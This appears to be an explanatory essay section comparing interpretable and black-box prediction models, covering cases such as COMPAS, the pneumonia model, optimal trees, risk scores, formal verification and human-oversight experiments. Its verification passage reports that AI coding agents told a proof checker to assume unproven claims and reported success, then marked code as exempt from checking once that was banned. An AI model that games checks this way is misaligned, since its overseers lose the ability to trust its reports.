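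Jerome Friedman, who developed gradient boosting, thought the share of possible improvement was the wrong measure. On a dataset of image segments, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement but was wrong 8.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the best method. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, points out that the linear method made at least 45% more errors on more than half of the datasets. If a program that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepts that the ratio of errors might be a sensible measure for postcodes, but notes that the postcode problem probably changes little over time. Friedman's ratio is also better for safety-critical tasks, because what matters is how many people the errors harm.

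Hand's claim about changing populations rests partly on data on personal loans from a British bank. He trained a linear model and a decision tree on 2,500 early customers, then tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would have had to wait about that long to learn which early customers repaid, and by the time it could use the tree, the lead was already fading.

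This example concerns two readable methods, so it doesn't show that black boxes become less accurate over time. Friedman agrees that changing populations are a serious problem but sees no reason why they should affect older methods less. Designers can make a modern method fit the training data less closely, and he advises them to do so more than ordinary tests suggest. The recent evidence supports Friedman, since a conventional deep network had the best average rank on BeyondArena's temporal splits.

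### Predicting who will be rearrested

The best-known example for critics of complex models is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested it on defendants from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS has 137 inputs, but a linear model with two, age and number of prior convictions, was nearly as accurate. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time and a logistic regression with seven inputs was right 66.6% of the time. Dressel and Farid also gave 400 online volunteers 50 short descriptions of defendants each, and the volunteers were right 62% of the time.

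The three-rule list from CORELS, which also predicts as well as COMPAS, uses only age, sex and prior offences. So few facts may be enough because reoffending varies so much with age. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* reports that 79% of the 220 defendants aged 18 to 20 reoffended within two years, compared with 47% of older defendants. The COMPAS data also fit the theory of noise. When Semenova, Chen and colleagues counted the small decision trees in the Rashomon sets of several datasets, they found more good trees for noisy datasets, such as COMPAS, than for cleaner ones.

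Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got similar results, with 64% accuracy for volunteers, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. They also showed that equally accurate methods can still differ in what they can do. In a version of the data about violent crime, only 11% of defendants were rearrested, so a rule that predicts no arrest for everyone is right 89% of the time. COMPAS and the logistic regression also scored 89%, but unlike the rule, they can rank defendants by risk.

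Lin and colleagues also tested ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and substance use, in data from two other states. The extra facts hardly changed the accuracy of their logistic regression, because few people had a predicted risk above 50% and the best yes-or-no prediction was nearly always "no". But they did improve how well it ranked people by risk. In the state where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that the model ranked riskiest included 80% of those who returned, compared with 58% for volunteers who saw the same facts. A model with two inputs may therefore match COMPAS in accuracy and still leave out useful information. The model with the extra facts was also readable, so this result supports using more inputs rather than a more complex method.

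### Predicting children's lives

The complex model in the COMPAS comparison was an old commercial product. The Fragile Families Challenge gave complex methods a better chance. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's grades, eviction and material hardship. The teams had 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, mostly from interviews and home visits between the child's birth and age 9. They trained their models on the outcomes of half the families, and the organisers kept the other half for testing.

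The organisers scored predictions by *R*², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best *R*² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for every family.

The organisers compared these results with a linear or logistic regression that used four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. The teams' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, so combining them helped little. The teams tended to predict poorly for the same families,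 such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades.

One would expect that pattern if chance, or something the interviews missed, largely determined the outcomes. But the teams also had six times as many variables as training families, which makes it hard for a flexible method to learn subtle patterns. The contest ran in 2017, years before tabular foundation models, and the complex methods of the time gained little from this dataset. A larger dataset might give a different result.

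### Forecasting aftershocks

In 2018, *Nature* published a paper on a deep network that forecasts where aftershocks will occur after a large earthquake. The network has six layers of 50 units and 13,451 parameters, and its input is 12 numbers describing the change in stress at a location. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, the classical physical measure.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced the network's AUROC of 0.85 and then matched it with a two-parameter logistic regression whose only input was the logarithm of the summed sizes of the stress components. They then replaced the stress, which scientists have to estimate from uncertain assumptions, with the distance *r* to the fault rupture and the average slip *d* along it, both in metres. This model had an AUROC of 0.86. It computes *z* = 10.18 −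 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d* and converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1. For an earthquake with 1 metre of slip, a place 10 kilometres from the rupture scores 0.71 and one 100 kilometres away scores 0.19.

The network had looked impressive mainly because its developers compared it with a weak alternative. Members of the same team had already reached about 0.85 with simple stress measures in 2017, and they acknowledged that such measures explained most of what the network did. Rudin's weaker proposal, which requires a comparison with interpretable methods, would have immediately shown that a simple model matched the network. Mignan and Broccardo suspect that errors in the stress estimates limit every model that uses them, however complex. They still expect deep learning to bring large advances in earthquake science.

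These cases are famous because the simple model tied, so they don't show how often ties happen. On general benchmarks, logistic regression usually loses.

### When every model is poor

If a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, that is a reason to prefer the simple one, but if both predict badly, perhaps nobody should use either. Even the best model in the COMPAS comparisons was wrong about a third of the time. In the aftershock study, only 5.4% of the places that either model scored above 0.5 had an aftershock.

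Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the purpose before considering a complex model. Policymakers should then check whether the complex model predicts better than simple models and human experts, and whether any improvement is worth the effort of building, testing and understanding it.

The answer to the first question depends on what happens to the people the model flags. A probation service could use the ranking by Lin and colleagues to offer support to half of its clients and reach 80% of those who would otherwise return to prison. But only 9% of all clients returned, so about 86% of the people in that half would not have returned anyway. Detaining them would be a grave injustice, though offering them unneeded support does little harm.

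### When equally good models disagree

A large Rashomon set has a drawback for the people being assessed. In the noisy version of the ward example, four rules have nearly the same error rate, but they disagree about all 40 patients who have exactly one sign. Two of the rules flag a patient whose only sign is fast breathing, and the other two do not. Whether a doctor sees her depends on which rule the hospital chose, and the accuracy figures give little reason to prefer one.

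Noise tends to increase the disagreement between good models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues measure this disagreement as the average share of cases on which two prediction patterns from the set differ, including each pattern's comparison with itself, which counts as zero. In the ward example, this figure rises from 10% to 20% when a quarter of the outcomes are reversed at random. It also rose in most of the 12 real datasets to which they added noise. So the noise that makes a good simple model likely to exist also tends to make the choice between good models more arbitrary.

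Complex classes also contain many nearly equal models, so choosing a black box doesn't solve the problem. With readable models, people can at least see what they are choosing between. A hospital could look for a model in the set whose predicted risk never falls as breathing gets faster, or one that relies on measurements its nurses trust. It could also list the patients on whom good models disagree and have a doctor examine them. On the ward, that would mean 40 extra examinations per 100 patients, so the hospital would have to decide whether it has enough doctors.

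## How is an accurate simple model built, and what does it cost?

Even if a good readable model exists for a task, finding it means searching through a vast number of worse ones. For tables with tens of inputs, a computer can now usually do this in seconds or minutes. Experts then have to read and correct the model, which is harder to automate. Powerful AI systems can help build simple models and can write programs with proofs attached, but people still have to check that the proofs concern the right property.

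### Optimal sparse trees

Most programs build decision trees greedily. They pick the yes-no test that best separates the outcomes, split the data, and repeat in each part without revising earlier choices. This method can miss an accurate tree. Suppose a pump fails whenever exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Half of the pumps fail whether valve A is open or closed, so a test of A alone looks useless. The same is true of valve B. A greedy program might therefore ignore both valves, although a tree that tests A and then B would always be right.

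Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, instead search for the tree with the lowest total of two things, its error on the training data and a penalty λ for each leaf:

total = error + λ × number of leaves

With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a tree with four leaves and 22% error has a total of 0.22 + 0.04 = 0.26. It beats a tree with eight leaves and 20% error, whose total is 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28. An extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than one case in 100.

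There are too many possible trees for a computer to try them all. With ten yes-no inputs, there are about 5 million trees of up to three levels and 9 × 10^20 of up to four. Hu and colleagues use branch and bound, as network verifiers do, to rule out many trees at once. The program marks some leaves of a partial tree as final and keeps splitting the others. Further splits can't remove the mistakes in the final leaves or reduce the number of leaves. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, the best total so far is 0.26, and a partial tree has six leaves, with the final ones misclassifying 21% of all cases. Any tree grown from it will total at least 0.21 + 0.06 = 0.27, so the program discards them all. It can also ignore any tree with 26 or more leaves, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.26.

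A completed search proves that no other tree has a lower total on the training data, but not that the tree will do well on new patients. The proof also depends on how the analyst turned measurements such as blood pressure into yes-no questions, since the program can only use the cut-offs it is given.

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were 1–2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points on some datasets. Billa and colleagues found optimal trees slightly less accurate, but theirs were also much smaller. An analyst who wants the extra accuracy may therefore have to lower the penalty on tree size and accept a larger tree.

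The search used to be slow. GOSDT, a successor to the 2019 program, took about 1,000 seconds on bicycle rental data. Babbar and colleagues noticed that good trees tend to make greedy choices near the leaves, where few cases and few splits remain. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly near the top and assumes greedy choices below. It took about 10 seconds on the same data with almost no loss of quality, and a faster variant took about one second.

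### Risk scores

Designers can convert a risk score's points to a probability with the logistic regression formula. The points plus an offset give the log-odds, the *z* in that formula. With an offset of −4, a patient with 3 points has log-odds of −1, which is a risk of 27%. One more point would raise the risk to 50%. If that step is too coarse, the designer can divide the log-odds by a fixed number. With a divisor of 2, the same 3 points would mean a risk of 38%. A printed table can list the risk for each total, so users don't need to do the calculation.

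*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a scoring table for patients having a breast lesion biopsied. A well-defined edge counts −5 points, an irregular shape 4, and an age of 60 or over 3. A 65-year-old patient whose lesion has a well-defined edge and no other listed feature scores −2, which the table converts to a 22.8% risk of cancer. If the shape were also irregular, the score would be 2 and the risk 50%.

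Designers often make such scores by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, which can throw away much of the information. Liu and colleagues give the example of weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. These round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three inputs drop out of the score and the largest weight becomes equal to the next two. Multiplying by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions. The designer then divides the total by 3 when calculating the risk.

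FasterRisk automates this in three steps:

1. It builds a logistic regression with only a few inputs, adding one input at a time and keeping the ten best partial models at each stage.
2. It swaps individual inputs to find other models that fit almost as well, which gives a sample of the Rashomon set.
3. It tries 20 multipliers for each model and rounds the weights one at a time, choosing each direction to offset the errors from earlier rounding.

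The whole process takes minutes. An older program, RiskSLIM, searches for the best whole-number weights directly. On a credit dataset, it reached its 15-minute limit for every score with more than one input. FasterRisk's scores were more accurate even when RiskSLIM had an hour. FasterRisk also produces many scores at once. A second score for the breast lesions performed about as well as the first (AUROC 0.859 against 0.853), so doctors could choose between them on medical grounds.

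### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is built from small trees, like ordinary gradient boosting, but each tree can use only one input. Suppose 10% of patients die. The model starts by assigning every patient a 10% risk, then adds a tree that uses only breathing rate. If patients who breathe fast die more often than predicted, this tree raises their predicted risk slightly. The next tree uses only age and corrects some of the remaining error. After the last input, training returns to breathing rate and repeats the cycle many times.

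Limiting each tree to one input makes the model readable. The model may contain a thousand trees for breathing rate, but they add up to a single curve. In ordinary boosting, one tree may combine breathing rate with age and blood pressure, so a single curve can't show the effect of breathing rate. If the model also includes terms for pairs of inputs, people can inspect them as heat maps. To make a prediction, the computer looks up one number on each curve and heat map and adds them.

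According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, an EBM took 22 seconds to train on heart disease data, 240 seconds on income data and 460 seconds on card fraud data. Better settings cut the time for the income data to 26 seconds without reducing the AUROC, although finding those settings took many training runs. In the paper's benchmarks, EBM and XGBoost were practically tied on income and fraud. On heart disease, EBM had an AUROC of 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851, but logistic regression had 0.895, so EBM's curves barely improved on it.

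### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-learning program trained on the same patients produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

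The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might send patients with asthma home, putting them in much greater danger. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the pattern too. They could have retrained the networks without patients who had asthma, but they had no way of knowing what other misleading patterns the networks had learned. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant patients also received more intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because they could correct its asthma weight by hand.

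Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with ten pairs of inputs, an early form of EBM, to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Doctors can correct such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other terms. But the data contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment, so doctors have to use medical judgement to decide how much asthma should raise the risk.

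The GAM also revealed problems that the rule learner had missed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) writes that a history of chest pain or heart disease appeared to lower the risk, presumably because these patients sought help sooner and received more care. He believes the 1990s network had learned these patterns too. If the hospitals had fixed only the asthma problem and used the network, the other problems would have stayed hidden.

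Nobody checked the old network, so we can only infer its errors. Because the network had only 46 inputs, a careful team could have changed each one in turn and observed how the predictions changed. That might have revealed the effect of chest pain, but it would have been less reliable for effects that depend on several inputs.

Caruana (2022) points out that a model that predicts asthma lowers risk scores better on an ordinary accuracy test, because the asthma patients in the test data also received intensive care. Correcting the model can therefore make it safer but seemingly less accurate. However, an insurer that wanted to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the asthma term as it is.

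In Caruana's view, deleting the asthma column before training wouldn't solve the problem either. The dataset also records wheezing, for example, so the model could learn part of the same effect from that. If the asthma column stays in, more of the effect appears in the asthma term, where doctors can see it and remove it.

### Using a powerful model to build a simple one

Control tasks, such as steering or balancing, often have no table of correct answers for training a decision tree. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, gets the answers from a trained neural network. It records what the network does in many situations and fits a tree to those choices. It then runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reached, adds these answers to the data and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be serious.

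The researchers extracted a tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both performed as well as the original networks. The proofs apply to the trees, so nobody has to verify the networks that trained them. But these were toy problems with a few inputs, and a small tree could not imitate a network that steers using camera images.

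For tabular data, the powerful model is now often a tabular foundation model. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models to reproduce the predictions of six foundation models on 19 health datasets. A tabular foundation model takes the training cases and their correct answers as input when it predicts, so its input would have included the answer to any training case it was predicting. The researchers therefore split the cases into five parts and had the model predict each part from the other four.

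The boosted trees trained this way with the LightGBM program kept 98.8–99.6% of the foundation models' AUROC, but an ordinary logistic regression trained without the foundation models' help did almost as well. Its average AUROC on the 16 yes-or-no tasks was 0.857, which is 98.5% of TabPFN-2.6's 0.870. The best LightGBM model had 0.865. The main benefit was speed, since the new models were boosted trees and small networks, and training them this way didn't make them any more readable.

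*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes TabDistill, a method that produces a readable model. Whoever builds a generalized additive model (GAM) has to choose which combinations of inputs to include, because there are too many to include them all. TabDistill fits TabPFN, a foundation model, to the data, uses a post-hoc explainer to find the combinations that most affect its predictions, and adds the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of GAM. An unfaithful explanation does less harm here than usual, because even if it leads to a poor choice of combinations, users can still see exactly how the finished EBM uses them.

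The researchers compared nine ways of choosing combinations of inputs on 79 small datasets. TabDistill's average rank was 3.5 for predicting numbers and 3.1 for predicting categories, against 4.6 and 3.8 for the usual method. In a separate comparison of six models, TabPFN itself had the best average rank (1.6), followed by the EBM with TabDistill's terms (2.3) and XGBoost (3.3). Ranks don't measure how large the differences were. TabDistill can also choose combinations of three inputs, which are hard to show on a single chart.

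Language models can also contribute medical knowledge. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses one to suggest yes-no rules for a bedside checklist. The model receives summary statistics but no patient records. An ordinary program tests each rule on the data and rejects those that predict poorly or duplicate others. The language model then removes medically implausible rules and proposes checklists, which the program scores. One checklist for cystic fibrosis has four rules, such as lung function at or below 50% of the expected value, and classifies patients who meet at least two as high-risk.

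Across eight hospital prediction tasks, these checklists had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk, 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a decision tree. The average fell to 0.59 when the language model wrote checklists without the data checks, so its ideas were useful but needed to be tested against data.

### AI-written code with proofs

A scorecard or tree usually runs as software, which can have bugs even if the scoring rules are right. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs, but according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), verified software is rare because people have had to write the proofs by hand. AI agents can now write many of these proofs. An agent receives a specification, which states in formal language what the program must do, and writes a program and a proof. A separate checker examines every step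 of the proof and either accepts it or returns errors for the agent to fix, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. The verified code may still be long and hard to read.

The success rate depends heavily on the programming language and the size of the task. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Dafny is designed for automatic proof, Verus verifies Rust programs, and models' training in Lean had mostly been on mathematical proofs. Agents have since improved, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in another Dafny benchmark.

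These tasks mostly involve short, separate programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 larger projects in which many parts depend on each other. Agents had to write all of a project's missing code and prove every specification. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects (63%) but proved nothing on the hardest ones. Agents often tried to prove each specification separately instead of first building up the shared intermediate results they needed. Some of their successes came from replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications and was easier to verify.

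The main task left for people is to check the specification. Suppose the specification for an insulin pump requires only that it never deliver more than 10 units an hour. A program that never delivers any insulin would provably satisfy it. Such mistakes are common even in material that experts have reviewed. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 entries of CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code, and its creators had accepted all 80. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method wouldn't catch the error in the insulin pump example, because that specification is easy to satisfy.

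*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a case where such an error passed verification. Philipp had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a language for high-reliability systems, and the checker verified all 49,280 proof obligations. One program still combined the ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. No specification mentioned the order, so no proof covered it. The program appeared to connect to a standard one, but the first encrypted message failed. For most of the collection, including this program, the proofs ruled out only run-time errors such as crashes and didn't show that the software worked as intended.

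The agents also cheated by telling the checker to assume what they couldn't prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, agents marked sections of code as exempt from checking. Some code needs exemptions, so Philipp couldn't ban them entirely, and a person had to review them.

The program that runs may also differ from the one that was verified. Some benchmarks use a language model to translate ordinary code into a form suitable for proof, and *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that this may change the code's meaning. AutoSpec instead uses a fixed, mechanical translation from Rust to Lean. Philipp's proofs concern the source code, so a faulty compiler could still introduce a bug, and the finished system still needs to be tested.

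### Comparing the costs

Computing time is now a small part of the cost of building most readable models, but not all. Caruana and colleagues also built a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Training it on data from 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs, took two to three days on ten computers.

A doctor who spent ten minutes on each of the pneumonia model's 56 terms would need about nine hours to review it. At the same pace, the readmission model's 4,456 terms would take more than 740 hours. Caruana and colleagues suggest looking at the terms that matter most for each patient, but a doctor who does this has checked only one prediction, not the whole model. A designer who wants people to read a model therefore has to limit its size, which may make it less accurate.

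Automation saves experts some work. In the 1990s, doctors divided each measurement in the pneumonia data into ranges by hand, with ten ranges for age. Caruana and colleagues' GAM instead learned its curves automatically from the original numbers, and its AUROC was about 0.01 higher than when they gave it the doctors' ranges.

The savings on verified code may be much larger. Philipp spent about 16 hours supervising agents on three security programs and paid €150 for the AI. One program took six hours, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program with the same kind of proof. That is a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold counting the time spent on review and preparing the agents' instructions. This is a single comparison, and Philipp already knew the field well enough to catch the agents' evasions.

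A tabular foundation model is a deep model that the user doesn't have to train, but it takes a lot of computing to run. In the tests by Tanna and colleagues, the fastest took 187 milliseconds per prediction run on a graphics processor, against 7 milliseconds for the LightGBM copies on an ordinary processor. Many hospitals have no graphics processors for this purpose, and some keep their systems off the internet or are not allowed to send data elsewhere. The hospital also has to keep its past patients' records available to the running system, whereas a scorecard needs only its points.

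The work needed for assurance is harder to estimate. By the rule of 3, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that a black box fails in fewer than 1 case in 10,000, and each new version would need another 30,000. TabPFN went from version 2 to version 3.5 in under two years, with several releases in between. The hospital could keep an old version, but it would miss the improvements that made the model attractive. A small tree may also need new accuracy tests after each change, but a computer can repeat the proofs of its safety properties in moments.

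Both kinds of model also need monitoring, and refitting when the patients change, as in Ebrahim's stroke example. When the hospital retrains a hand-corrected GAM, the new data will again show patients with asthma doing well, so the dangerous term will come back unless someone has recorded the correction and applies it again.

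## Do people catch more errors when they can read the model?

The doctors who corrected the pneumonia model had time to study its curves before anyone used it. A nurse or judge using a finished model has to notice its mistakes while handling a case. In experiments, showing such users how a model works has rarely helped them catch its errors and has sometimes made them miss more. Readability is more useful to auditors looking for bad rules before release and to people who want to challenge a score.

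### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Each version of the model made the same predictions whether or not participants saw the formula.

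In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which was far too much.

People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though its estimates were more accurate than their own. On the three-bathroom apartment, the model's price was too high, and people who saw a formula corrected it less than people who didn't, even though the formula showed the cause of the error.

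| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of showing the formula on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | People corrected the error less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

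The researchers think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. People who saw the formula may also have fixated on the high price they had just calculated with it. The last two experiments suggest asking users for their own judgement first and warning them when a case is unusual. Both remedies would work equally well with a black box.

The participants were laypeople using an unfamiliar formula, so trained staff might do better with a familiar score. Rudin gives the example of 2HELPS2B, a six-item score that estimates a critically ill patient's risk of seizures from a brain recording and medical history. She argues that doctors can adjust such a score for facts it leaves out, and reports that using 2HELPS2B shortened monitoring by 63.6% per patient. This reduction shows that the score is useful, but it doesn't measure how often doctors notice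 when the score is wrong.

A more recent experiment used a GAM instead of a linear formula. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and showed some of them the model's curve for each of its six inputs. Seeing the curves did not significantly change whether people chose to use the model or how accurate their predictions were. Letting people adjust the model's predictions made them more willing to use it. The study had only 40 to 56 people in each of its six groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the curves.

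*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether more detailed AI advice and written explanations help people tell good advice from bad. The AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice. Even if they found the right answer every time they overrode a mistake, they would have been right in only 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. The type of advice changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice.

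### Do explanations protect clinicians?

The best-known medical experiment tested post-hoc explanations rather than readable models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Wiens and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians from 13 US states nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw image-based explanations alongside the AI's predictions.

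Jabbour and colleagues found that a standard AI with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased AI. The University of Michigan, where the researchers worked, said the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians therefore had a visible clue that the AI was wrong, as did the people who could see the price of a bathroom.

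An AI's mistakes can strongly influence even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. To be useful, an explanation has to overcome this influence.

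*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Some of the evidence is positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The result probably depends on the explanation and the task, so a hospital that expects staff to catch a model's errors should test whether they do. It could add deliberate errors to practice cases and count how many of them staff notice with and without the model's workings on the screen.

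### Finding a bad rule before release

An auditor can study a model for days without having to treat a patient at the same time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were in a similar position. They read their model's formula, saw that it put a very high value on extra bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. They note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Yet showing participants the same formula made them less likely to correct the model's mistake.

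AI systems may now be reducing this advantage. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 flawed copies with one planted error each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, so that a patient whose predicted risk should have been 50% got 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value.

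The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could not see inside the models, only submit invented patients and get predictions back. It found the planted error in 69 of 72 audits, typically in about 16 minutes. The one error it missed, in all three attempts, was the smallest reversed risk factor. The asthma effect in the pneumonia model was also a reversed risk factor, so an audit like this might have found it without a readable model.

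However, GPT-6 Astra was told which three kinds of problem to look for. An ordinary program that Liu and Yang wrote to search for them found all 24 errors. Neither result shows how well such audits find errors that nobody has thought to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a predefined test, mostly because they described real but small effects, and 15% described something the researchers could not find in the model.

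An auditor can be more certain of having checked everything when the model is readable. They can read every leaf of a small tree and know that it has no other rules, but querying a black box tells them only about the cases they try. In this study, using a readable model would not have reduced accuracy, because the clean logistic regressions had an AUROC of 0.794 and the other models had between 0.789 and 0.794.

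### Challenging a score

The people a model assesses often have the strongest reason to look for errors, and they may know facts that its users don't. Rudin's example is Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017) explains that he had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, but the parole board turned him down in 2016 after he received a high COMPAS score. He discovered that one of the inputs was wrong. The company kept the weights secret, so he could not show how much the error had raised his score, and nobody corrected it. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same faulty score and won parole.

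Rudin says the board denied him parole because of the miscalculated score. That may be true, but without the weights, outsiders cannot tell whether the correct input would have lowered the score enough to matter. With NEWS2, anyone with the chart can work out the effect of a wrong input. If a nurse enters 12 breaths a minute for a patient who took 22, the mistake removes 2 points, so a patient who should have scored 6 and received an urgent review scores only 4.

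Rodríguez's main obstacle was secrecy, though, and there are ways to address that besides a readable model. If the company had let his lawyer run COMPAS again with the corrected input, the lawyer could have seen how much the score changed without understanding the model. Readability matters more when someone accepts the inputs but disputes the rule, for example by arguing that it gives too much weight to an arrest at a young age.

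Neither kind of access helps if officials won't listen. ProPublica reported in 2025 on TIGER, a risk score in Louisiana. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners it rates low-risk can ask for parole. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, lost his parole hearing under the law because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. In 2021, before the law, Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history, but he persuaded the parole board that the score was wrong about him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Alexander said he had no idea how TIGER worked, but knowing the full formula would not have gotten him a hearing.

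### Black boxes with good explanations

Defenders of black boxes can argue that explanations now show most of what a readable model would, without the loss of accuracy. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) support this argument with a simple test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turn a black box's post-hoc explanations into one curve per input, as in a GAM, then add up the curves and measure how well the total predicts.

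On yes-or-no tasks, the black boxes had an average AUROC of 0.917, and a GAM trained directly on the data had 0.900. Curves from the explanation tool SHAP reached 0.895, and those from LIME 0.845. A user could therefore keep the black box's extra accuracy and still get SHAP explanations with almost as much predictive information as the GAM. Selbæk and Hammer say their results tend to count against Rudin's position but don't settle the debate.

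The test measures how much information the explanations contain, but not whether a person can understand or use it. An explanation spread across 40 inputs could score well and still be useless to a doctor. The test also doesn't measure whether people can audit the model, challenge its decisions or find out how to get a different result.

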